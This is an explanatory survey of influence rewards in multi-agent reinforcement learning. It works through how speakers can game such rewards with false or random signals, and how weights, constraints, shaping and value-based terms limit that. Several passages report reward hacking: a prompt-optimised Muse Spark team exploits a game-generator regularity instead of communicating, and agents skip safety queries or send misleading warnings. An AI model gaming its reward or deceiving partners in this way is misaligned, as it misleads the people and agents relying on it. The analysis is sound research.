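Response-level influence, I(J; Y), counts any change in what the second model writes. If two plans are equally likely, and one leads to an algebraic solution and the other to a geometric one, they can have one bit of influence on the text and none on the reward, provided both solutions are always correct. Reward-level influence, I(J; R), does not count such changes, but it also does not count a change from one wrong answer to another. When the reward is either right or wrong, reward-level influence cannot exceed one bit.

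Reward-level influence still doesn't distinguish influence that raises reward from influence that lowers it. If a planner chooses a good plan and a bad one equally often, we can tell from the measure that the choice matters, but not which plan is better.

A message can influence the final answer even when choosing a different message would not change the estimated success rate. Chen and colleagues sampled four messages for each of 150 maths questions and continued each message four times. On 23 of the 75 questions where the message had most influence over the final answer, all four messages had the same estimated success rate. With so few continuations, some real differences may have gone unnoticed.

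Chen and colleagues train models on how a message affects the team's final reward, rather than on either kind of influence. They keep everything before a given message fixed, substitute alternative messages, let the rest of the team finish, and compare the average final rewards. If the prize in the two-door game is on the left, the comparison gives "left" a credit of 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 and "right" a credit of −0.8. After training with this method, a two-model team solved 82.8% of problems on a maths benchmark, compared with 74.5% for the better of two rival methods. The method requires a record of everything the later models read, so nobody can use it on a person, whose memory of the first message cannot be reset.

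Counting influence also overlooks messages that an agent never sends. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which each agent must choose among options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the agent's partner can find out which one, by giving up a small reward of its own to make a query. The partner can then post a warning.

In this game, agents with selfish incentives failed mainly by not looking for the information, rather than by passing on useless or misleading warnings. Malenfant varied the agent's share of the reward for team success while a scripted partner always played its part. The agent could earn 0.35 from its own task, and the query carried a penalty of k, so querying raised its total reward only if its share exceeded 0.35 + k. GPT-5.6 Sol never queried just below this threshold and always did just above it. Claude Opus 4.8 queried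 in 46.3% of decisions where doing so lowered its reward, and Fable 5 did so in 97.9%.

An influence reward would give these agents a reason to post warnings, but a false warning that the partner believed could earn as much as a true one. Rewarding only the team's final result can instead lead agents to exploit a flaw in the game without communicating. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the prompts of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise the game's overall score. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3% and the agents told each other almost nothing. They had picked up that the program generating the games always gave the unsafe option the highest visible payoff. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed that regularity, and to zero when he reversed it.

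## Weighting influence against the task reward

The simplest way to stop an agent gaming its influence reward is to give that reward less weight. In the combined reward αe + βc, where e is the task reward and c is the influence reward, an agent loses more by harming the task than it gains from extra influence if β is small enough relative to α. How small β has to be depends on the game.

### Break-even weights

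Suppose the speaker in the two-door game shares the listener's task reward, so that both earn one point when the listener finds the prize. In the lopsided game, where the prize is on the left 90% of the time and the listener always opens the named door, a truthful speaker averages α + 0.469β per round. A speaker that tosses a coin averages 0.5α + β. Tossing the coin pays more when

0.531β > 0.5α, or β/α > 0.942.

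A designer might conclude that any ratio below 0.942 is safe. It isn't, because the speaker has better alternatives than a coin. It can say "right" whenever that is true and add some false "right"s when the prize is on the left. If it says "right" in a share m of all rounds, the listener wins 1.1 − m of them, and the speaker averages

α(1.1 − m) + βH(m),

where H(m) is the entropy of its announcements. At the truthful value, m = 0.1, each small increase in m raises the entropy at a rate of log₂(0.9/0.1) = 3.17 bits. The first false "right" therefore pays as soon as β/α exceeds 1/3.17, or 0.315. Above that ratio, the speaker's best choice is

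m = 1 / (1 + 2^(α/β)).

At a ratio of 0.5, the speaker says "right" in 20% of rounds, the most a learning listener will tolerate. At 0.942, where the coin first matches the truth, the speaker's best strategy is already to say "right" in 32% of rounds, and an obedient listener wins only 78% of the time. So the safe ratio is about a third of what the comparison with a coin suggests.

In the original game, the prize is equally likely to be behind either door, and the listener follows the speaker 90% of the time. A speaker that always says "left" earns no influence reward, and the listener wins half the time. A speaker that always names the wrong door earns 0.531 bits but cuts the listener's wins to 10%. If the speaker shares the listener's reward, naming the wrong door earns a higher total reward than always saying "left" when β/α exceeds 0.4/0.531, or 0.753. A truthful speaker earns the same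 0.531 bits and the listener wins 90% of the time, so a speaker that shares the listener's reward and can tell the truth will do so at any weight. The 0.753 threshold matters when the speaker can influence the listener only by harming it.

These thresholds depend on the size of the prize, the base of the logarithm and the number of listeners, as well as on the influence reward itself.

| Set-up | Some false "right"s beat the truth | Coin beats the truth | Wrong door beats a constant signal |
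|---|---|---|---|
| Prize worth 1 point, influence in bits | 0.315 | 0.942 | 0.753 |
| Same, with natural logarithms | 0.455 | 1.358 | 1.087 |
| Prize worth 10 points | 3.15 | 9.42 | 7.53 |
| Four listeners, speaker shares the reward of one | 0.079 | 0.235 | 0.188 |

A weight that is safe in one program can therefore be unsafe in another that uses the same formula. Adding listeners to a game can also make a safe weight unsafe, because the influence reward sums over listeners and the speaker's own task reward may not grow with their number.

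All of this assumes that the speaker's task reward favours a winning listener. If it favours a losing one, lowering β does not help, since the speaker would mislead the listener even without an influence reward. In the lopsided game, a higher β would help the listener a little. A speaker that earns one point for each miss, with no influence reward, names the wrong door every time, and an obedient listener never wins. With a very large β, the same speaker does best by saying each word equally often, so it has to tell the truth in some rounds, and the listener wins 40% of all rounds.

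### The weights that worked

Jaques and colleagues increased the influence weight linearly from a low starting value to its final value, a schedule known as a curriculum. They searched jointly over the final weight and how long the increase took. The best settings were as follows.

| Version | β, Cleanup | β, Harvest | Ramp, Cleanup | Ramp, Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible actions (basic) | 0.146 | 0.224 | 140 | 140 |
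| Model of other agents | 0.620 | 2.521 | 40 | 226 |
| Messages | 2.752 | 4.825 | 1 | 8 |

The ramp lengths appear to be in millions of steps, but the two for messages would then fall below the paper's range of 20 million to 350 million.

An apple is worth one point in both games, but these weights should not be compared with the break-even figures above. The basic version in Cleanup used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed one bit per listener. With four listeners and a weight of 0.146, the influencer could earn at most 0.58 points of influence reward per step, less than one apple. The message version in Harvest used the KL divergence, seven symbols and a weight of 4.825. A speaker with four perfectly obedient listeners could average 54 points per step if the program used bits, or 38 if it used natural logarithms. Real listeners responded to few messages, so the speakers earned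 far less, but the weight alone would not have kept their influence reward low.

The curriculum delays the incentive to game the reward without removing it. In the lopsided game, if β/α rises from zero to one over 140 million steps, the speaker does best by telling the truth for the first 44 million steps, until the ratio passes 0.315. After that it gains by adding false "right"s, and by the end of the ramp it says "right" in a third of rounds. Curiosity researchers usually do the opposite, starting with a large bonus and shrinking it as the agent learns the task.

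### Why zero task weight worked for messages

In Cleanup, the best message agents gave task reward no weight (α = 0) in training the part of the network that chose symbols, and they still outscored agents in which that part learned from task reward alone.

Task reward still trained everything else, including the listeners' responses, so listeners could ignore a useless symbol. It probably also had the most effect on the layers that symbols and actions shared. Jaques and colleagues multiplied the message part's training loss by 0.0758, so the influence reward's effective weight in those layers was roughly 2.752 × 0.0758, or 0.21, which is close to the weight that worked in the basic version.

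Task reward is also a poor signal for learning which messages to send. A message changes the speaker's own apple count only if a listener reads it, moves differently and so affects the apples the speaker later finds. Most of the variation in the speaker's apples has other causes, so a positive α may add more noise than guidance. In Harvest, however, the best message setting had α = 1.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they trained language models on games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which players hide their roles and vote. When they rewarded only winning, learning was unstable, and in Werewolf the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but finished at about 0.38. They got clearer gains by rewarding a model for guessing other players' roles and for moving votes towards chosen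 targets, and then used the win rate mainly as a check. Their influence reward specified which way votes should move, whereas a divergence measures only how much behaviour changes. The gains in influence depended on how specifically the reward described the intended effect.

### Choosing weights by their results

Jaques and colleagues picked these settings because they gave the highest collective reward. A setting that led agents to send noise or to harm one another would have scored badly and been dropped. The published weights therefore show that good settings exist, but not how many of the settings tried led to gaming or how close the good ones were to a break-even point. The paper also plots the five best settings for each version, which still beat the baselines, but these too were chosen for their high scores.

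Agents with an influence reward don't need to see each other's rewards, which is one of the method's advantages. Tuning β by collective reward weakens this advantage, because whoever does the tuning has to see all of the rewards. Someone who deployed such agents among strangers could not tune β this way.

A designer who can see every agent's reward can also add the others' rewards directly to each agent's task reward. Jaques and colleagues rewarded each agent for its own apples plus η times everyone else's. The best η was 0.85 in both games, and collective reward rose. But in Cleanup, every solution that scored more than 20 points in total left at least one agent with a score of zero or less. So a speaker that shares its listeners' rewards, as the break-even calculation assumes, may still sacrifice one listener for the others.

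More elaborate rewards need more tuning. Kölle and colleagues propose a reward with three influence terms and seven adjustable weights. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a single scale factor, λ, to add its influence bonus to the team's reward. The bonus compares the predicted effect of an agent's action with the average effect of the actions its policy might have chosen. It therefore averages zero under the agent's own policy, so an agent can't accumulate reward by acting at random. Actions with unusually large effects still get a larger bonus, so λ has to be small enough that the bonus doesn't outweigh the team's reward.

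### Letting the weight adjust itself

Single-agent research on curiosity has the same tuning problem and has gone further towards solving it. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, compared agents with and without a curiosity bonus on 61 Atari games. A run with the bonus had a 49% chance of outscoring a run without it. The bonus helped in games where points were rare and distracted the agent in games where points were easy to find. The researchers also tuned the bonus's weight separately for some of the games, and no single weight worked well across them.

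Their method, EIPO (extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation), trains two policies side by side. One learns from task reward plus the bonus, and the other from task reward alone. The constraint is that the first must earn as much task reward as the best possible policy would. Since nobody knows what that best policy would earn, the second policy stands in for it. The first policy's reward is

(1 + μ) × task reward + bonus,

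where μ is a multiplier that the program adjusts. If the policy with the bonus falls behind on task reward, μ rises and the bonus matters less. If it is ahead, μ falls.

In the lopsided game with α = β = 1, the speaker would start adding false "right"s, and the listener would win less often than with a truthful speaker. The multiplier would then rise until 1 + μ reached 3.17, where false "right"s no longer increase the speaker's reward, so nobody would have to calculate that value in advance.

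On the Atari games, a run with EIPO had a 65% chance of outscoring a run with no bonus, and a 59% chance of outscoring one whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule. In most games μ rose during training, but in some it fell, which means more exploration was useful late in training in those games. The gains were less consistent with a different curiosity bonus, so the method may itself need some tuning.

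Later work has applied the idea to language models. *IR³* (2026) splits a learned reward into a legitimate part and a part that models exploit, and limits the second. A multiplier strengthens the penalty when a model's exploitation exceeds the limit and relaxes it when exploitation falls. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) also uses a constraint against an agent that exploits its reward.

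None of these tests used a reward for influencing other agents. EIPO's comparison would be less reliable with such a reward, because the other agents keep learning. Its two policies could face listeners who had already adapted to one of them, so the gap between the policies' returns would partly reflect this adaptation.

### Bonuses that cancel out

A different approach leaves the weight alone and designs the bonus so that it cannot change which policy is best. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to do this with a potential, a function Φ that gives each situation a number. The agent's bonus for moving from situation s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of N steps the middle terms cancel, leaving

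γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent's actions don't affect the starting situation, and the designer can set the final potential to zero. Every policy then collects the same total bonus, so the bonus can speed up learning but can't make a worse policy score higher than a better one.

An influence reward doesn't have this form. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to convert almost any bonus into this form. The agent receives the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, and then loses all of it, adjusted for discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an episode of 100 steps, a bonus of 1 on the first step leads to a deduction of 2.70 on the last, which is worth 1 when discounted back to the first step.

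The agent still learns from the bonus because the deduction comes so late. In a grid puzzle where an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, agents with no bonus almost always ran out of time at the two harder settings. At the setting that distorted the best policy most often, agents with an ordinary exploration bonus settled after 6.07 million steps and took 62.0 steps per episode, while agents with the converted bonus settled after 1.26 million steps and took 51.2 per episode. For the conversion to work there, Forbes and colleagues also had to subtract a running average from the bonus. In the easiest setting, agents settled faster with the ordinary bonus, perhaps because those with the converted bonus discovered too early that it was worth nothing in the end.

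The proof requires that the bonus at each step not depend on the agent's later actions. This excludes empowerment, but the influence reward seems to qualify, since it depends on the action the influencer has just taken and on the listener's response. In the two-door game, the conversion would cancel the coin-tosser's extra 0.531 bits by the end of the episode, so tossing the coin would only lose it prizes.

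The long delay is also the method's weakness. At a discount factor of 0.99, an episode of 1,001 steps turns a first-step bonus of 1 into a final deduction of about 23,000. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with long episodes and very few points, where agents with the converted bonus never scored. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) offers a more general version that can take back each bonus after a shorter delay, but it did worse than the plain bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*. A third method, which shrank the bonus to zero by the middle of training, did well at first and then got worse as the bonus disappeared.

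The 2025 paper's own method, ADOPS, changes the bonus only when the bonus would otherwise alter the agent's preferences. The agent estimates future task reward and future bonus separately. If an action is worse for the task than the agent's usual behaviour, the program cuts its bonus until the action is worse overall. If the action is at least as good for the task, the program raises its bonus where necessary. In the lopsided game, ADOPS would reduce the bonus for a false "right" and leave a true one attractive. A version that phased in these corrections during training beat the plain bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The method's guarantee depends on accurate estimates, and in a game with several learners, an action's value changes whenever the others' policies do.

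*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of reward-shaping methods. The classic guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged covers a fixed potential, but modern bonuses change as the agent learns. How fast they can change without destabilising the learner is still an open question. An influence reward changes even when the influencer's policy stays the same, because the listeners are also learning.

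### Protecting the optimum also protects the dilemma

When a team shares one reward, a designer wants a guarantee that the bonus won't change the best policy. In Cleanup and Harvest that guarantee would defeat the purpose, because Jaques and colleagues added the influence reward to change what selfish agents do. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that potential-based bonuses leave the Nash equilibria of a multi-agent game unchanged. Such a bonus might steer learners towards a better equilibrium if the game has several, but it can't make cooperation an equilibrium where it wasn't one before.

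In the box experiment, freeing the trapped partner may take a step that the influencer could have used to eat an apple. If so, EIPO's constraint would rule it out, and so would the conversion that takes the bonus back, because both protect only the influencer's own task reward. Protecting the partner's apples too would require measuring them, which the influence reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

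An influence reward can make a selfish agent generous only if it can change which policy is best for that agent, and a reward that can do this can also make an agent deceptive or erratic. A weight or constraint can limit the size of this change but doesn't control its direction.

### Caps and conditions

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) trains language models with a bonus for varied answers. The bonus already had a guarantee of the potential-based kind, but the researchers worried that the model might still chase diversity during training. They therefore added two cruder safeguards, capping the bonus and giving it only for correct answers.

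Both rules would help in the lopsided game. A truthful speaker earns 0.152 bits for the common word. If the reward were capped at that amount, both words would earn the same as long as the speaker used each at least a tenth of the time, and any positive task weight would then favour telling the truth. But a designer would need to know how often the prize is on the right to choose that cap.

Giving influence reward only when the listener finds the prize is a less complete fix. A coin-tosser earns one bit in half the rounds, an average of 0.5, which is still slightly more than a truthful speaker's 0.469. But the advantage is small enough that tossing a coin beats telling the truth only when β/α exceeds about 16, up from 0.942. Falsely saying "right" becomes worthwhile at about 2.85, up from 0.315, so the condition leaves about nine times as much room for error in the weight.

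### Rewards for being predictable

Another way to offset the incentive for erratic behaviour is to reward an agent for doing what its team-mates expect. *ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) takes this idea from animal groups, whose members coordinate by anticipating their neighbours. Each agent learns a model that predicts its next observation from its current view and action. It uses this model to estimate what its neighbours expect, based only on what they can see, and loses reward in proportion to the average prediction error. Against opponents, the sign flips, so the agent earns reward for being hard to predict.

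In a task where three agents must spread out over three goals, agents with this reward scored 155.9 or 141.0, depending on whose expectations the reward used, against 139.1 with the task reward alone. The two curiosity rewards that Ma and colleagues tested did worse than the task reward alone. When two agents had to keep two opponents away from a target, rewarding them for being unpredictable to the opponents raised their score from 4.6 to 19.5. With six agents of differing size and speed, however, curiosity did better than predictability, possibly because the agents were harder to model.

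A reward for predictable actions works against an influence reward, because an influencer's average influence reward cannot exceed the entropy of its own actions. Suppose the speaker in the lopsided game loses δ points for each bit of surprise in its announcements, as the listener sees them. With an obedient listener, the influence reward for an announcement equals its surprise, so the reward and the penalty combine into a single weight of β − δ. The penalty therefore has the same effect as lowering β by δ, and it shrinks the truthful speaker's reward as well as the coin-tosser's. If δ exceeds β by more than 0.213α, the speaker does best by always saying "left", and the listener loses the 10% of prizes that are on the right.

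The two cancel exactly only when the listener always obeys. Otherwise the penalty is larger, because a surprising announcement incurs it whether or not anyone responds.

ELIGN, the reward that Ma and colleagues used, is milder than this. Its predictor is given the agent's action, so the reward penalises unpredictable consequences more than unpredictable choices. A speaker that chose its words at random would lose little if the listener responded reliably to each one. ELIGN might therefore be compatible with an influence reward, but it would do little to stop the speaker from choosing words at random.

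Ma and colleagues also caution that "predictability does not imply legibility", meaning that an agent can be easy to predict without its actions revealing what it is trying to do. The listener learns nothing from the speaker that always says "left", even though that speaker is perfectly predictable.

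## Paying only for influence that raises value

A smaller weight or a cap reduces what a speaker can earn by misleading a listener, but a lie and a useful warning still earn the same influence reward. Several researchers have therefore put the listener's results into the formula, but how they do so matters. In the two-door game, one such reward gives a coin-tossing speaker nothing, while another gives it more than half of what a truthful speaker earns.

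### Influence on what happens next

*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* compares a reward for any influence with a reward for influence that raises value. Both are designed for teams whose shared reward is hard to find, such as two agents that score only if both get through a locked door. Each agent also earns a curiosity bonus for visiting unfamiliar places.

The first reward, EITI (exploration via information-theoretic influence), depends on how much agent 1 changes the odds of what happens to agent 2 next:

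log ( p(s₂′ | s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) ).

Here s and a are an agent's state and action, and s₂′ is agent 2's next state. The numerator is conditioned on both agents' states and actions, and the denominator only on agent 2's. If agent 1 has no effect on agent 2's next state, the two probabilities are equal and the reward is zero. The average reward is the mutual information between agent 1's state and action and agent 2's next state, given agent 2's current state and action.

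The second reward, EDTI (exploration via decision-theoretic influence), also depends on how good the outcome is for agent 2:

u₂ + γ ( 1 − p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂) ) V₂(s′).

V₂(s′) is agent 2's value, the return it can expect from the situation the two agents have reached. γ is the discount factor, and u₂ is agent 2's curiosity bonus. The term in brackets is positive if agent 1 made the outcome more likely and negative if agent 1 made it less likely. The formula is a way to train agents to increase what the paper calls the value of interaction, which is agent 2's expected return given what agent 1 is doing, minus the average of that return over everything agent 1 might have been doing.

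The bracket always has the same sign as EITI's logarithm, but their averages differ. Write p for the probability of an outcome with agent 1's influence and q for its probability without. The average of the bracket over outcomes is

Σ p (1 − q/p) = Σ p − Σ q = 0,

whereas the average of log(p/q) is the KL divergence, which is positive whenever there is any influence. So under EDTI, influence alone earns nothing on average. Agent 1 has to shift the odds from outcomes that are worse for agent 2 to outcomes that are better.

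In the original two-door game, suppose the listener's next state is the door it opens, which has a value of 1 if the prize is there and 0 if not, ignoring curiosity and discounting. The bracket is 1 − 0.5/0.9 = 0.444 when the listener obeys and 1 − 0.5/0.1 = −4 when it doesn't. If the speaker is truthful, the listener wins when it obeys, which is 90% of the time, so the speaker averages 0.9 × 0.444 = +0.4. If the speaker names the wrong door, the listener wins only when it disobeys, which is 10% of the time, so the speaker averages 0.1 × −4 = −0.4. A speaker that chooses which door to name by coin toss averages zero. EITI gives all three speakers 0.531 bits.

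EDTI also stops the speaker from drifting towards saying "right" when the prize is on the left in the lopsided game, where the prize is on the left 90% of the time and the listener always obeys. Naming the door with the prize earns one point more than naming the other door, however often the speaker has used each word. Even a speaker that cannot see the prize would learn to say "left" every time, because "left" earns 0.8 more on average, and the listener would still win 90% of the time.

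The size of the reward is still a poor guide to how much the speaker helped. Suppose the speaker says "right" in half of all rounds, including every round in which it is true. The listener wins 60% of the time, compared with 90% without the speaker, but the speaker still averages +0.1 because the formula compares each announcement with the speaker's other announcements, not with silence. Ruling out such cases takes a separate condition that the listener does better by following the signal than by ignoring it.

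This comparison happens to work well in the game where two players gain by matching each other's choices. If both follow a shared coin toss, each averages 6 points. The value of interaction is calculated by keeping one player's choice and redrawing the coin. The other player then follows the new toss and matches only half the time, so the average falls to 3 points. The coin is therefore credited with the difference, 3 points per player.

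### The maze with four rooms

The paper tested whether EDTI can ignore useless interactions in secret-room, a 25 × 25 grid maze with four rooms and four switches. While an agent stands on the first switch, the doors to all three rooms on the right are open. Each of those rooms has a switch that opens only that room's door. The team earns 1,000 points if both agents reach the upper right room, and nothing otherwise.

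One agent can affect another's movements in six places: the first switch paired with each of the three doors, and each of the other three switches paired with its own door. Only two of these help the team. One agent has to hold the upper right door open from the first switch, and the other agent, once inside, has to hold it open from the switch in that room.

After 7,400 training updates, EITI still rewarded interactions at all three doors about equally. EDTI's reward was noisy at first but by then clearly distinguished the two useful pairs, and its agents performed better.

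In a simpler maze with one door and two switches, both interactions were useful. EITI's reward highlighted them within 100 updates. EDTI's reward took about 2,100 because it first had to learn the value of reaching the other side of the door. More generally, EITI did better than EDTI in tasks where every interaction served the goal, since EDTI had no useless interactions to filter out. In the simpler maze, agents trained with the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, plus curiosity, did not learn to get both agents through the door in 9,000 updates.

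They also tried adding the other agent's bonus and value directly to each agent's reward, instead of the change in value. This signal was much noisier because an agent also received credit for whatever the other had achieved alone. The counterfactual comparison removes that credit.

### Multiplying influence by the listener's reward

Kölle and colleagues put three kinds of influence into one formula, with a separate weight on each:

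w₁ × influence + w₂ × influence × listener's reward + w₃ × change in listener's value.

The program sums two terms over all listeners. The first is the raw influence reward, and the second gives the speaker a share of whatever the listener earns, in proportion to the speaker's influence. Influence can be either the KL divergence or the pointwise measure, log₂(p(j | k) / p(j)), where j is the action the listener took.

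In the original two-door game, suppose a listener earns 1 for finding the prize and 0 for missing it, and the average uses the speaker's own frequencies. With the KL divergence, influence times reward is 0.531 × 0.9 = 0.478 for a truthful speaker, 0.266 for a coin-tosser and 0.053 for a speaker that always names the wrong door. This ranks the three correctly, but all of them earn more than a speaker with no influence, which earns zero. With the pointwise measure, the figures are 0.763, 0.266 and −0.232. The coin-tosser still earns a positive reward, but the misleading speaker now loses reward, because a misled listener finds the prize only when it makes the choice the speaker made unlikely, and the pointwise measure is negative for that choice.

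These figures depend on where zero is set on the reward scale. The listener's incentives would not change if the prize earned half a point and a miss lost half a point, or if the prize earned nothing and a miss lost a full point.

| Speaker's reward | Listener's points, win / miss | Truthful | Coin | Wrong door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence × reward | 1 / 0 | 0.478 | 0.266 | 0.053 |
| Divergence × reward | 0.5 / −0.5 | 0.212 | 0 | −0.212 |
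| Divergence × reward | 0 / −1 | −0.053 | −0.266 | −0.478 |
| Pointwise × reward | 1 / 0 | 0.763 | 0.266 | −0.232 |
| Pointwise × reward | 0.5 / −0.5 | 0.498 | 0 | −0.498 |
| Pointwise × reward | 0 / −1 | 0.232 | −0.266 | −0.763 |
| EDTI's change in value | any of these | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

Adding a constant to every reward raises or lowers each speaker's average by 0.531 times that constant, because the average influence is 0.531 bits for every speaker. If rewards are never negative, this rewards noise. If they are never positive, it can penalize honesty. In the third row, a truthful speaker averages −0.053 and does better by saying "left" every round, which makes the listener win four fewer rounds in ten. EDTI avoids both problems because its bracketed term averages to zero.

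A speaker with nothing useful to say has an incentive to choose its words at random. In the lopsided game with an obedient listener, rewards of 1 and 0, and a speaker that cannot see the prize, "right" is usually false, but it is also the rarer word, so it has more influence when it is true. The two words earn the same once the speaker says "right" in about 18% of rounds, and training would settle there. The listener then wins 76% of the time instead of the 90% it would win alone. A speaker that sees the prize is less likely to do this, since a false "right" makes the listener lose and so earns no immediate reward.

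The third term of Kölle and colleagues is weaker than it looks because it uses the listener's own estimate of its value, which depends only on what the listener sees and hears. EDTI's value, by contrast, depends on the situation of both agents, including where the prize is. A listener with a truthful speaker expects to win 90% of the time whether it hears "left" or "right". Its estimate doesn't change with the message, so neither a truthful speaker nor a liar earns anything. If one message did raise the listener's expectations, the speaker could earn reward by repeating it, whether or not it was true, until the listener learned to expect less from it.

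### One task, three seeds

Kölle and colleagues tested each term separately in a game called Consume/Explore. Each of four agents has its own production line, which initially makes one item per ten-step cycle, and an agent earns a point for each item it consumes. It can also explore, which earns nothing immediately. Every 2,000 successful explorations raise everyone's production by one item per cycle, up to five. An agent exploring alone may fail, but two exploring at once always succeed.

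All three versions finished with a higher total return than agents with only a curiosity bonus. The curiosity-only agents beat agents with no bonus, which got worse as training went on. Influence times reward gave the highest return and the most consistent results. The agents rewarded for raw influence explored most within an episode, which surprised the researchers because those agents did not share in the others' discoveries.

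The evidence is thin because it comes from one small task, with three random seeds per version. The best-performing setting also differs from what the formula suggests. It used the pointwise measure and counted only the listener's curiosity bonus as its "reward", giving no weight to the points the listener earned. The speakers were therefore learning to steer others towards unfamiliar situations, not towards points. That worked in a game whose whole difficulty was getting agents to explore. In the best runs, two agents did most of the exploring and the other two mostly consumed, so the group's total return does not show that each listener gained.

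Yu and colleagues use a similar product, but with a gate in place of the listener's reward. They measure how much an agent's action changes its teammates' predicted futures, then multiply the result by the gate, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the team's advantage. The advantage is the reward the team has just received plus the value of its new situation, minus the value of the old one. Removing the gate lowered performance, but keeping the gate and looking only one step ahead lowered it more. On Predator Prey, the final return was 57.6 for the full method, 47.3 without the gate and 41.8 for the one-step version. On three StarCraft maps, the full method won 88.8% of games, the version without the gate 84.4%, the one-step version 82.5% and the plain learner 75.6%.

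The gate can reduce an agent's influence reward to zero but not below, so harmful influence at worst earns nothing. If the gate were 1 after a win and 0 after a loss, the two-door figures would again be 0.478, 0.266 and 0.053, and the coin would still earn reward. The gate is also the same for every agent at a given step, so an agent that gets in a teammate's way can still collect reward if the rest of the team has just done something good. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose a shared gate as a conservative filter, not as a way to work out which agents deserve credit.

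### Sorting good episodes from bad ones

Another approach judges whole episodes rather than single actions. *PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) begins with a game in which rewarding coordination for its own sake makes a team perform worse. Two agents have to rescue animals, and an agent that reaches one can hold it for eight steps while its partner catches up. The team's points at the end depend on which animals the two agents are with.

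| | Tiger | Deer | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiger** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Deer** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Cat** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The team loses 30 points if an agent is left alone with the tiger. If an agent is left alone with the deer, the team loses either 30 or 10 points, depending on the agent.

The best plan is for both agents to rescue the tiger, but learners have trouble finding it. If an agent's partner picks among the three animals at random, choosing the cat earns 3.67 points on average, the deer −5.67 and the tiger −6.33. So both agents start with the cat. One of them can then raise the reward from 5 points to 6 by switching to the deer, and the other can raise it to 7 by following. After that, neither can gain by switching alone. If one tries the tiger while the other stays with the deer, the reward drops from 7 points to −30.

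Rewarding mutual information between the agents' choices does not help them escape. If both always rescue the tiger, their choices never vary, so the mutual information is zero. If they rescue the same animal as each other, chosen at random each time, the mutual information rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, but they average 7.67 points instead of 11.

Li and colleagues tested two methods of this kind. One rewards mutual information between any two agents' actions, and the other rewards mutual information between the agents' behaviour and a random signal they share. Both led agents to settle on the deer or the cat more often than Li and colleagues' own method did. By the two methods' measures, agents that rescued the deer or the cat together were highly correlated, sometimes more than agents that rescued the tiger.

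Their solution keeps two stores of past episodes. An episode goes into the positive buffer if its return beats both the recent average and the worst episode already there. Once the buffer is full, new episodes replace the worst ones, so its quality keeps rising. Every other episode goes into the negative buffer, which drops its oldest entries first. Two neural networks then estimate the mutual information between the state of the game and the joint action of the whole team. One learns from the positive buffer to tell real pairs of states and actions from shuffled pairs, which gives a lower bound. The other learns from the negative buffer to predict the team's action from the state, which gives an upper bound. The team's reward at each step is

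task reward + a × (estimate from good episodes) − b × (estimate from bad episodes),

where a and b are weights. Agents therefore earn more for acting as they did when things went well, and less for repeating what they did when things went badly.

How the episodes are sorted affects what the agents learn. When Li and colleagues trained the first estimator only on episodes in which both agents had gone for the tiger, new agents quickly learned to do the same. The agents settled on the cat when the estimator was trained only on episodes with the cat. The method performed worse when all the episodes went into one ordinary buffer.

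In the two-door game, sorting works well if each round is its own episode. Even if the speaker chooses its announcements by coin toss, the announcement is true in 90% of the rounds the listener wins and 10% of the rounds it loses. The positive buffer would therefore contain mostly true announcements, and training would push the speaker towards honesty. But if an episode lasts 100 rounds, a lucky one might have 55 wins, and only 54% of its announcements would be true. In an unlucky one with 45 wins, 46% would be true. The difference between the buffers is then almost too small to learn from. Yu and colleagues object more generally that feedback on whole episodes is too coarse to show whether a specific action should be encouraged. In their robot-control tasks, Li and colleagues sorted 50-step pieces of episodes instead of whole ones.

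Li and colleagues' two-buffer method outperformed the alternatives on six simulated tasks with small moving agents and on two robot-control tasks, and it improved a leading StarCraft method on six maps. In a chase with 24 pursuers, only one other method learned to cooperate, and it took three times as long. In later tests on the six StarCraft maps that Yu and colleagues used, the two-buffer method won 69.4% of games on average, less than the plain learner's 73.3%. Those tests used a different base algorithm, which may explain part of the gap. Tuning may also have contributed, because the best values of a and b ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1 between tasks, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a poor choice hurts performance.

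### What these rewards cost

Jaques and colleagues wanted agents to learn without seeing each other's rewards. Most value-based designs drop this restriction. During training, EDTI gives each agent access to the states, actions, rewards and value functions of all the others. This is reasonable for a team of robots that one company trains together, but much less so for agents with different owners. Kölle and colleagues suggest that one agent could send its reward to another as a message, but an agent with its own interests might misreport it.

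The program also has to estimate the probabilities in EITI and EDTI. In small mazes, it can count how often each transition happens. For one maze, this took a table of 100 million entries and 1.6 gigabytes of memory per agent. A neural network with 74,800 parameters estimated the probabilities using 0.6 megabytes, but the rewards were noisier and the agents took slightly longer to learn.

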